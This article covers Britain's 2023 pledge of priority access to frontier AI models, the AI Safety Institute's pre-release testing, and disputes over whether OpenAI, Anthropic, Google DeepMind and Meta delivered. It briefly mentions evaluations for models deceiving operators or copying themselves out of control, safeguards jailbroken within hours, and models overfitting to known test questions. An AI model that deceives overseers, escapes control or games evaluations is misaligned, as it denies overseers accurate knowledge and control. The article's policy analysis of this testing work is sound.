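# The 2023 UK pledge of priority access to AI models and the disputes over its delivery

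## The 2023 announcements and the institute that was to test the models

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in a speech that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had committed to give the British government "early or priority access" to their AI models so that its researchers could study the risks. The commitment was voluntary and not legally enforceable. A small government taskforce took on the research, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute. Press reports in 2024 said that most of the companies had not let the institute test their models before release, while the companies had their own complaints about the tests. The dispute over what the companies promised and whether they delivered it has continued since.

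The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when released. The best-known examples are the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies that train frontier models are called developers.

### Why a government would want a model before release

Before 2023 only the developers could test a frontier model thoroughly, and they stood to gain from releasing it. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that preceded the institute, warned in its first progress report of companies "marking their own homework". The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives further reasons for creating it. Developers' safety research followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require information that governments keep secret, since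 testers can't judge a model's advice on building a weapon without knowing the right answer. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it.

Most of this would justify testing a model at any time. The case for pre-deployment access, which means giving outside testers access to a model before customers or the public, is that a release is hard to undo. A developer that learns of a danger before launch can delay the release, retrain the model or strengthen its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. If the developer learns of the danger a month after launch, people will already have had that time to get dangerous help from the model.

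The tests themselves go by the name of evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the founding paper listed four areas for the first ones:

- help that a model could give to criminals or hostile states, for instance with cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- harm to society, such as manipulation and biased outputs;
- the strength of a model's safeguards against people trying to break them;
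- abilities that could let a model slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The AI Safety Institute described several kinds of test. A "human uplift" evaluation measures how much more harm a person could do with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. An agent evaluation gives the model software tools and a longer task to find out how far it can plan and act with little supervision. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

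Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to "confidently rule out all risks". A clean result therefore means only that the testers found no danger with the time and access they had, not that the model passed. This is a large part of why the terms of access were disputed.

### The speech of 12 June 2023

The pledge came out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023 between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They talked briefly about economic opportunity before Sunak turned to the risks. A year and a half later, TIME described what he obtained from each of them as "prerelease access" to their latest models.

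Sunak used different words in public about three weeks after the meeting, when he opened London Tech Week, an industry event, with a speech that was mostly a pitch to investors. His plan for safe AI had three parts: research at home, a global summit and better public services. The pledge was part of the research. Sunak named the three developers and said they had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). The access was meant to "help build better evaluations" and improve the government's understanding of "the opportunities and risks of these systems".

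That sentence is the whole of the June pledge as Sunak announced it. It contains no date, list of models or reference to their release.

In the same passage Sunak cited £100 million for an "expert taskforce" and said that Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. Ministers had already announced the money on 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, for a wider purpose. They wanted to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models (large models, like those behind ChatGPT, that can serve many tasks) and to spread their use through the economy. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services. The April announcement covered safety as well as growth and adoption.

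Reporters immediately noticed gaps in the pledge. Engadget, in *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*, found it unclear what data the companies would share, and cautioned that Britain would not necessarily get complete access to the models or their underlying code. Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying that it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, without a legal framework, the companies could end up shaping the government's approach to their own safety.

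The UK government put the pledge in writing on 18 June in a press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The release repeated Sunak's wording almost exactly and named the taskforce as the recipient of the access, but gave no further terms.

### What officials and developers worked out in private

According to TIME, officials had negotiated the pledge's wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to establish what the agreement meant. Britain might receive the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which would allow a much deeper examination than a conversation with it. The developers might instead move their models onto secure government machines, or just provide a link to a model running on their own computers, where they could watch the tests.

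Officials asked for the weights, and the companies refused. Weights are a developer's most valuable property, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, including undemocratic ones. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. To deal with the risk of snooping, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. TIME saw the episode as an early sign that the companies held the power, because officials needed their goodwill more than any particular form of access.

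Public descriptions of the pledge grew more generous. In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In October, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models".

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June, when the science department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later he reported that the taskforce's team had more than fifty years of such experience between them. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a statement to Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier.

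### The Bletchley testing agreement

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and produced two documents that are easy to confuse. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China reached an understanding about testing. This Bletchley testing agreement is the one relevant to model access.

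The text is a chair's statement, that is, the host's written record of what a session concluded. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. On the government side were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Some accounts give a shorter list: Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a law firm's summary, leaves out xAI.)

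According to the statement, these participants recognised the importance of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of AI models for national security, safety and societal risks. The tests should take place both before and after the models are deployed. Developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety testing. Governments recognise their growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries are evaluated externally, in line with local law and working with other governments as appropriate. They also plan to share results with the countries where a model will be used, when they can do so safely. The first milestone for Britain's new institute was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

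Sunak used stronger terms in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he called the outcome a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In the accompanying press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it a "historic agreement" and promised testing "before and after" release. Hassabis and Amodei both welcomed the institute in the release, but neither mentioned handing over models.

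On the day of the announcement, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Sunak's remarks suggest it was voluntary. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that he thought "binding requirements" would probably be needed eventually, but wanted to move quickly without laws for now. In the government's own press release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

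### An institute without legal powers

The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit, took over the taskforce's researchers, chair and safety work. The task of finding new uses for AI in public services stayed in the science department. According to the institute's founding paper, it "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The companies had made their June pledge to the taskforce, and it did not automatically carry over to the institute. The UK government wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

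Developers therefore still decided whether to release a model, as the trade association techUK (2024) reminded its members the following February. They also decided whether to show it to the institute, which has never had the power to compel access. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid depending on good relations with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". This dependence is greater because most of the leading developers are American, and even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company.

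Governments have since renamed the institute and moved it within Whitehall without changing this. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", though the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias, which the founding paper had listed among its first priorities. Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

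The institute's first published results, in May 2024, came from models already on the market, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Tests before release came to light mainly through system cards, which developers publish with a model to report their own tests and often those of outsiders. By January 2025, TIME had identified at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The White House later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It has reportedly withdrawn that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

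### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak announces the June pledge at London Tech Week. |
| 7 September 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce. |
| 2 November 2023 | Eleven governments and ten companies join the Bletchley testing agreement; Britain launches the AI Safety Institute. |
| First half of 2024 | The press reports that most of the companies have not given access before release, and that developers are unhappy with the tests. |
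| May 2024 | The institute publishes its first test results, on models already available to the public. |
| January 2025 | TIME reports that the institute has tested at least three frontier models before launch. |
| 14 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute. |
| July 2026 | The government moves the institute to the Cabinet Office. |
| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports the White House request to hold new models back from British testers. |
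| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that the Trump administration has reversed the request. |
| December 2026 | The institute's access to unreleased models still depends on the developers' consent. |

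## The case that the companies did not deliver

By the spring of 2024 officials had told the public more than once that developers had agreed to testing before release. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in organising the summit, said in evidence for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that one result of the summit was an agreement by nine leading developers to do "pre-deployment testing" for "the most extreme risks". In February the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley "that governments should test their models before they are released", and that it had started testing "models from leading AI companies".

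The companies' critics believed what officials had said about the pledge. They thought the developers had made a safety promise and then neglected it once it interfered with releasing products.

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, told Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, that developers would soon release more sophisticated models. He asked whether the institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had changed their models when the institute requested it. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment. She would not name the models, calling that "highly commercially sensitive information". Her only answer about changes was that the government expected "relevant action" wherever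 testers found risks.

### Politico's report of April 2024

Two days later Politico published *Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal*. It reported that Google DeepMind was the only one of four large developers that had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release.

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in a newsletter summary of the story that the company had not given the institute a chance to test them first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He said that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do it.

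Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and that neither had given the institute access. It cited "four people close to the matter", who could have been officials, company staff or outside advisers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said on the record that the company's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute.

The accusation against Anthropic is more serious than those against OpenAI and Meta, because Anthropic had already released models that the institute had not tested. OpenAI and Meta had yet to release theirs, so either could still have given the institute access beforehand, though the testers would have had to work quickly. Meta had not been part of the June 2023 pledge and had only joined the Bletchley testing agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the three companies Sunak named in June, and the third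 had given access.

Four unnamed sources are better evidence than one, but nobody outside Politico can tell whether they knew the facts independently or were repeating each other. They may also have had reasons to talk. An official struggling to get access to models, for instance, might have hoped publicity would help.

The on-the-record replies are better evidence than the unnamed sources. Clark's remark makes little sense if Anthropic had already given the institute its March models to test. Clegg explained why Meta would rather deal with the Americans, which would be an odd answer if Meta had already given the British access. Apart from the unnamed sources, there is much less evidence for the claim about OpenAI.

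The institute's own statements mostly fit Politico's finding that a single model had been tested before deployment. Its February statement referred to "models" and "companies", which suggests that more than one developer was taking part. But in May AISI claimed less, writing that it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed" and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment. TIME's list of models tested before launch also fits, since Gemini Ultra is the only one on it that came out before Politico's story. None of this rules out a test that the government and a developer kept confidential.

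### How campaigners and MPs took it up

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the reported failures a "strong signal" that people should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. It argued that competition pressures developers to keep up at the expense of safety, even those that sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic. If that is right, even a sincere promise to hold a model back for testers is likely to fail when a competitor is about to launch. The center concluded that governments should turn such commitments into law, and pointed to the British government's plans for "targeted, binding requirements" and to a Californian bill that would have let people sue developers over safety failures.

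The newsletter went further than Politico by stating that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models" before deployment, although two of the three had not yet deployed the models in question.

Readers raised a more basic objection in the comments, where several doubted that the companies had made any such commitment. One long reply went through the public evidence, which consisted mainly of Sunak's speech and a government press release. Its writer thought it likely that the companies had made some kind of verbal agreement and then violated its spirit. They had not, however, "violated specific concrete commitments released in writing". The writer also found it telling that none of the companies quoted by Politico had denied making a commitment. Someone at the newsletter then reworded its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. (Whether any published text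 promised access before release is a dispute of its own.)

Critics also differed on which companies had made the commitment. *Safety first?*, an essay on the limits of testing AI models from the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on the reporting and said that three out of four major developers had failed to deliver. It listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to pre-release access. The four companies in Politico's findings included Meta but not Microsoft.

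Clark's committee published its report on 28 May 2024, the last it would issue before the general election. The MPs were careful about what they knew. They wrote that the reported difficulties would undermine the institute's mission "if true", and they referred to the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. But they asked for a lot:

- the models that the institute had tested before deployment, with the nature of the tests and a summary of the findings;
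- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change that they were asked for;
- the models that the institute had been unable to get, and why;
- the names of any developers that had refused access, with their justification.

The last request was the one that could put pressure on the companies. A voluntary commitment carries no fine, so about the only penalty a government can impose is to embarrass a company that breaks it. Ministers cannot do that while they keep the list of cooperating companies secret.

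The MPs were less cautious when they presented the report to the press. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* describes a refusal, without qualification, as "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley. In it, Clark said that the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute. For Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, a reporter asked the science department whether the institute had tested every model that the companies had agreed to provide, but the department did not respond.

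The official answer took more than seven months and came from the new Labour government, elected in July. It was published on 10 January 2025 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers replied that the institute was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. They also promised to establish the institute by act of Parliament.

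This left the committee's main request unmet. According to a second law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers reported that work was continuing on securing access agreements with frontier developers, covering testing before and after deployment. So fourteen months after Bletchley, the government was still negotiating the terms of its access to models. This helps the critics a little, but it does not show that any developer had refused access, since a company can lend a model for testing without a standing agreement, and by then some had.

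### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Politico story reflected better on Google DeepMind than on its competitors, but a year later the company faced an accusation about a different promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley, Google and fifteen other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two of the eight commitments concern outside testing. Under the first, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and considers the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, it explains "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

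Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing at the time about safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would describe them in a model card, its name for a system card, when the model went into full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then released the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

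When Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the institute had had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not say, although it had provided earlier Gemini models. Google published the model card on 16 April without mentioning outside testers. Twelve days later it added a 17-page document with details of particular evaluations. In it the company reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and acknowledged "third-party external testers" without naming them.

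The activist group PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, held its biggest protest to date, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). Its volunteers also emailed their representatives, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by the time the group released it on 29 August. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. Fourteen sit in the House of Commons, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Oxford.

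The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their main argument was that a company has deployed a model "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it, even if the company calls it "experimental". If that label exempted a release, a developer could postpone its safety obligations indefinitely by never declaring the release final. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and state for each release which government bodies had tested the model and when. Baroness Kidron, one of the signatories, said that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent".

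A Google spokesperson responded that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), an article for Fortune, quotes the same statement. Someone who read only that statement could easily conclude that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 before its public release.

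Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute and with outside firms such as Apollo Research, but that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

This is better evidence than anything in the Politico story, because the company was describing its own conduct and had an interest in describing it favourably. It shows that Google released a model it considered the best in the world to the public before giving it to the British government's testers. The model may still have been tested for safety, since Google had said in April that it ran its own tests before the release. TIME also didn't report how long after 25 March the institute had to wait.

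Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less clear, and PauseAI's own verdict is more measured than the letter. Its background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that Google violated the "spirit" of the first commitment by publishing its first safety report weeks late and leaving out external testing. The argument cannot go much further, because the words "as appropriate" let a company decide how much weight to give outside tests. PauseAI alleged an explicit violation only of the eighth commitment, on the ground that Google would not say whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. This seems right for the five months from March to August. Google then answered, but only after a letter from sixty politicians and an enquiry from a magazine.

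The letter doesn't mention the June pledge, but the facts about Gemini 2.5 Pro are also relevant to it. Sunak had announced "early or priority access", and it is hard to see what priority the institute had over a member of the public who opened the Gemini app on 25 March.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group singled out Google because Google DeepMind is based in London, but that it was worried about other companies too. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI published its report on the Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. Nolan also cited Meta's thin model card for Llama 4 and OpenAI's decision to publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI said was "not a frontier model". These examples support the complaint that developers were getting careless about disclosure. They are weaker evidence about access, because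 whether a company published a report on a model does not show whether it gave the model to the institute. In September, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all still sharing models with government testers in Britain and America.

Ministers have not acted on the signatories' request for a public account of each release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the science department. He said that, because of commercial and security sensitivities, the government "does not give a running commentary" on which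 models it has been able to test.

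## The companies' complaints about scope, timing and consequences

In early February 2024, two months before Politico's story, the Financial Times reported that AI developers wanted the institute to speed up its tests and say what the tests were for. Digital Watch's summary of the story, *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, names Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies applying the pressure. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) lists the same companies only as parties to the Bletchley testing agreement, so it isn't certain that all of them complained. Anthropic appears on neither list.

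The Financial Times relied on unnamed people "familiar with the process" and others close to the companies. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reports that Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute on robust evaluations and best practice, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. The Financial Times's sourcing is no better than Politico's, but it matters less here because anyone can check whether the institute had published answers to the companies' questions. The companies were asking which tests the institute would run, how long they would take, how it would report its findings and what would happen if it found a fault.

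The Bletchley testing agreement has no list of tests, no timetable and no procedure for a bad result. On 5 February, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the three-month-old institute had 23 technical researchers. His public reply to the complaints was that the companies had agreed to testing before release. That explains why they should submit their models, but it doesn't answer their question about what would happen once they did.

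The institute gave a fuller answer on 9 February, when it published an account of its approach to evaluations.

### Which tests the institute would run

A developer that knows what outsiders will test can run similar tests itself, fix what it finds, and have the right engineers available during the busiest weeks before a launch. It can do little of this if it knows only that a government wants to look for danger.

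In its February account, the AI Safety Institute kept broadly to the four areas in its founding paper, and said that on misuse it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. Testers would begin with automated sets of questions, which are broad but shallow, and use the results to decide where human experts should probe further. The institute said it chose models by estimating the risk of harmful capabilities from the computing power used in training, and by considering how widely people would be able to use the model. It admitted that these were rough measures.

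A developer could work out from this whether its next model was likely to qualify for testing, and on what subjects. It could not find out the test questions, because the institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results.

The institute was right not to give away its test questions. A developer that has seen them can train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the model may still answer similar ones that aren't in the test. The developer need not intend to cheat, since engineers fix the failures they know about. But the institute could have disclosed more without revealing the questions, such as their format or how it scored the answers. It partly did so in the spring, when it publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to write and run its tests.

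Government contracts gave the companies another reason to ask about the scope of testing. According to Digital Watch, the institute had allocated £1 million for testing whether people could "jailbreak" chatbots, meaning get around their safeguards through prompts, and whether chatbots could help with spear-phishing, which is fraud by personally targeted email. The contracts also covered "reverse engineering automation", which Digital Watch describes as automated analysis of source code and MSPoweruser describes as a tool for analysing models in depth. The first description sounds like a test of a model's hacking skills, but the second could mean reverse-engineering a company's most valuable property, so a developer would reasonably want to know which was meant before handing anything over.

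### How long the tests would take

By the time a model is finished, its developer has usually told customers roughly when to expect it and set aside the computers to run it, and competitors are preparing their own launches. A test of unknown length is harder to accommodate than a long test of known length, because the company can't plan around it.

Neither of the institute's February documents said how long testing would take. The institute may not have known, since it had only just begun testing unreleased models. It gave figures later, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes a pilot scheme with three levels of testing:

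- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- Standard tests add manual work and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests involve experts attacking the model at length, and sometimes studies of how much it helps real people with a task. They can take several weeks.

If a result at one level is worrying or surprising, the testers move to the next. How long testing takes therefore depends partly on what they find, and the institute could not honestly have promised every developer the same number of days. It could have given a range, as it eventually did.

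Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, published in March 2024, had proposed much the same design. Developers would first run very fast automated tests, set to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger, and experts would examine a model more thoroughly only if those tests raised concerns. The two sides disagreed little about how testing should work, but they still had to fit it in before a launch.

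### A hypothetical launch

Suppose a developer has its final model ready 14 days before launch, and the tests the institute wants to run take 21 days. (These numbers are invented.) The tests would finish a week after launch. The real shortfall is larger, because the developer also needs time before launch to fix any problems the tests find. If fixing a problem and letting the testers check the fix takes five days, the whole process takes 26 days, which is 12 more than they have.

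They could find the 12 days in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the developer gives up | What the institute gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Launch 12 days late and run every test on the final model | The launch date, and possibly its lead over a competitor | Nothing |
| Launch on time and cut the tests to 9 days | Five days of its engineers' time for fixes | The slowest tests |
| Launch on time, but start testing an earlier version 12 days before the final model is ready | Secrecy about an unfinished model, and staff time while it is still being built | Certainty that the results apply to the released model |

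By the institute's figures, cutting the tests to nine days would leave enough time for the light tests and perhaps the standard ones, but not the elevated tests. The institute wants those when the quicker tests have found something worrying.

Under the third arrangement, the testers spend 12 days on the early version and nine on the final one, which leaves five days for fixes. The institute has considered doing most of its testing this way, on what it calls "proxy" models. But a model can change in its last weeks of training. Testers might conclude that the early version can't help a would-be bomber, skip the slow test on the final version, and miss that the final version can. The institute said that how to define "sufficiently similar" was still an open scientific question. Even so, this looks like the best of the three arrangements, because it keeps both the launch date and the full set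 of tests.

Outside testing only works if the developer tells the testers its schedule well in advance. The 2025 paper *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* makes the general point that outside testers can prepare better if they know when training will finish. The institute said that it designs its tests and drafts the form of its reports before it receives a model, so that it can start at once.

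The complaint about speed therefore depends on what the developer does. Companies could reasonably have asked the institute for a timetable, and for preparation that did not use up testing time. But in the example the developer set the 14-day limit itself by choosing both the handover and launch dates. If a company wants testing to finish sooner but does not offer an earlier start, the institute has to run fewer tests.

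### How the institute would report a fault, and what would follow

If testers tell a company that its model can help with a cyberattack, the company's engineers need to know which requests produced the help, how often, and whether the safeguards were switched on. They need this information early enough to fix the problem. The company will also want to know who else will be told.

The government replied to the Financial Times that the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that where it found risks, ministers "would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". In its February account, the institute added that it offered its feedback without any warranty of accuracy and would publish only a selection of its results. This must have looked lopsided to developers, since the government expected them to act on findings that it would not vouch for. But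 the disclaimer was honest, because testing of this kind was new and the institute described its own results as preliminary.

The bigger gap was that nobody had said what counted as a fault. In one exercise, the institute and Faculty AI, a London firm, tried to break the safeguards of language models already in use. Simple prompts worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. If breakable safeguards were enough to stop a launch, probably no developer could have launched anything. In another exercise, the institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%, but these results don't establish the score at which a company should delay a release.

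The companies were right about this, and the institute has more or less said so. It wrote in *Early lessons* that it had begun work on "capability thresholds", levels of ability that should trigger some action to reduce the risk, and hoped to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. It also said that it and the companies still needed a shared understanding of what developers should do when a model crossed a threshold, which the companies had been asking for since February.

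Gale reports that the people close to the companies also said no law required the companies to change a model or delay its release because of the institute's tests. This was correct, since the agreement was voluntary.

Companies had reason to ask about the consequences of a bad result even though there were no legal ones. A government could still make trouble for a company in other ways, such as publishing the result. Under the Bletchley testing agreement, governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be released, and in the same week as the Financial Times story, ministers said more about "future binding requirements" for developers. A company could reasonably ask whether a poor result would reach its customers, or officials in Washington, before it had a chance to respond.

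The legal point would be more troubling if it were a statement of intent. If a developer learned of a serious danger from the testers and launched anyway, the test would have informed the government without protecting anyone. No report shows that a company planned to do this, and the unnamed sources may only have been describing the law. Developers could easily have addressed the worry by promising to reply to each serious finding before launch, either with a fix or with their reasons for not making one, while keeping the final decision for themselves.

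Feedback later became more routine. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes ongoing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' systems and help strengthen their safeguards.

### Nick Clegg on separate tests in every country

Nick Clegg told Politico in April that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute because AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction".

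He had a point about the number of governments. Eleven, counting the European Union as one, had joined the Bletchley testing agreement. If each took the 21 days in the example above, one after another, the tests would take 231 days, or more than seven months. Running them all at once would be quicker, but the developer would have to support 11 teams of testers in the weeks before a launch and trust each of them with an unreleased model.

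The agreement partly supports him, since it gives each government a role in testing models developed in its own country, which for Meta means the United States. However, it also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models released in their countries, so Britain had not agreed to leave the testing of American models to the United States.

Clegg's argument was also premature, because the American institute was not ahead of the British one in 2024. TIME put the British institute's budget at about ten times that of the American institute, which did not sign agreements for pre-deployment access with OpenAI and Anthropic until August. TIME mentions no such agreement with Meta. If Britain had stepped aside in April, quite possibly no government would have tested Meta's next model before release. The lack of testing would have mattered more for Meta than for its competitors,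 because Meta let people download the weights of its models. A company can add safeguards after launch to a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Cooperation between governments is a better way to avoid duplicate testing than choosing one government to do it. Anthropic suggested that countries develop common standards and experiment with "mutual recognition", under which each would accept the others' tests. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began to organise joint tests. Clegg made a broader version of the argument at a conference in June, warning that AI rules could fragment unless countries found a common approach, according to IAPP's *AIGG 2024 some closing thoughts on AI regulation*. The argument for joint testing is persuasive, but it does not justify withholding a model from the one government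 that was ready to test it.

### Jack Clark and Marc Warner on what was practical

Jack Clark told Politico that testing models before release was difficult, which is surprising on the face of it. British testers could do much of their work through a chat interface, and giving a few more people access to one should not be hard for a company that serves many customers.

For more thorough testing, the institute asked in its *Early lessons* for a version of each model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because testers otherwise can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. It also wanted to turn other safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and hold regular technical discussions with the company's staff. A version that refuses nothing is the one a developer would least want to leak. The institute took this risk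 seriously enough to use code names for each main company and each pre-release test.

Clark was right that good testing is difficult, but there is little sign that Anthropic used the difficulty as an argument against testing. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, from 2023, called for mandatory testing by outsiders before developers release advanced systems. In the March 2024 essay, the company said it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, although it wanted a small set of precisely defined tests so that smaller companies could afford them. *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says* (Miller, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei told a meeting of safety experts that November that compulsory tests would be necessary within a year or so, but that the rules had to be flexible.

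The essay also weakens Clark's excuse. In it, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how to run such tests and that companies should learn through practice runs. The company released Claude 3 that same month, reportedly without letting the British institute test it first. A limited trial on one of the Claude 3 models would have been the sort of practice run Anthropic recommended.

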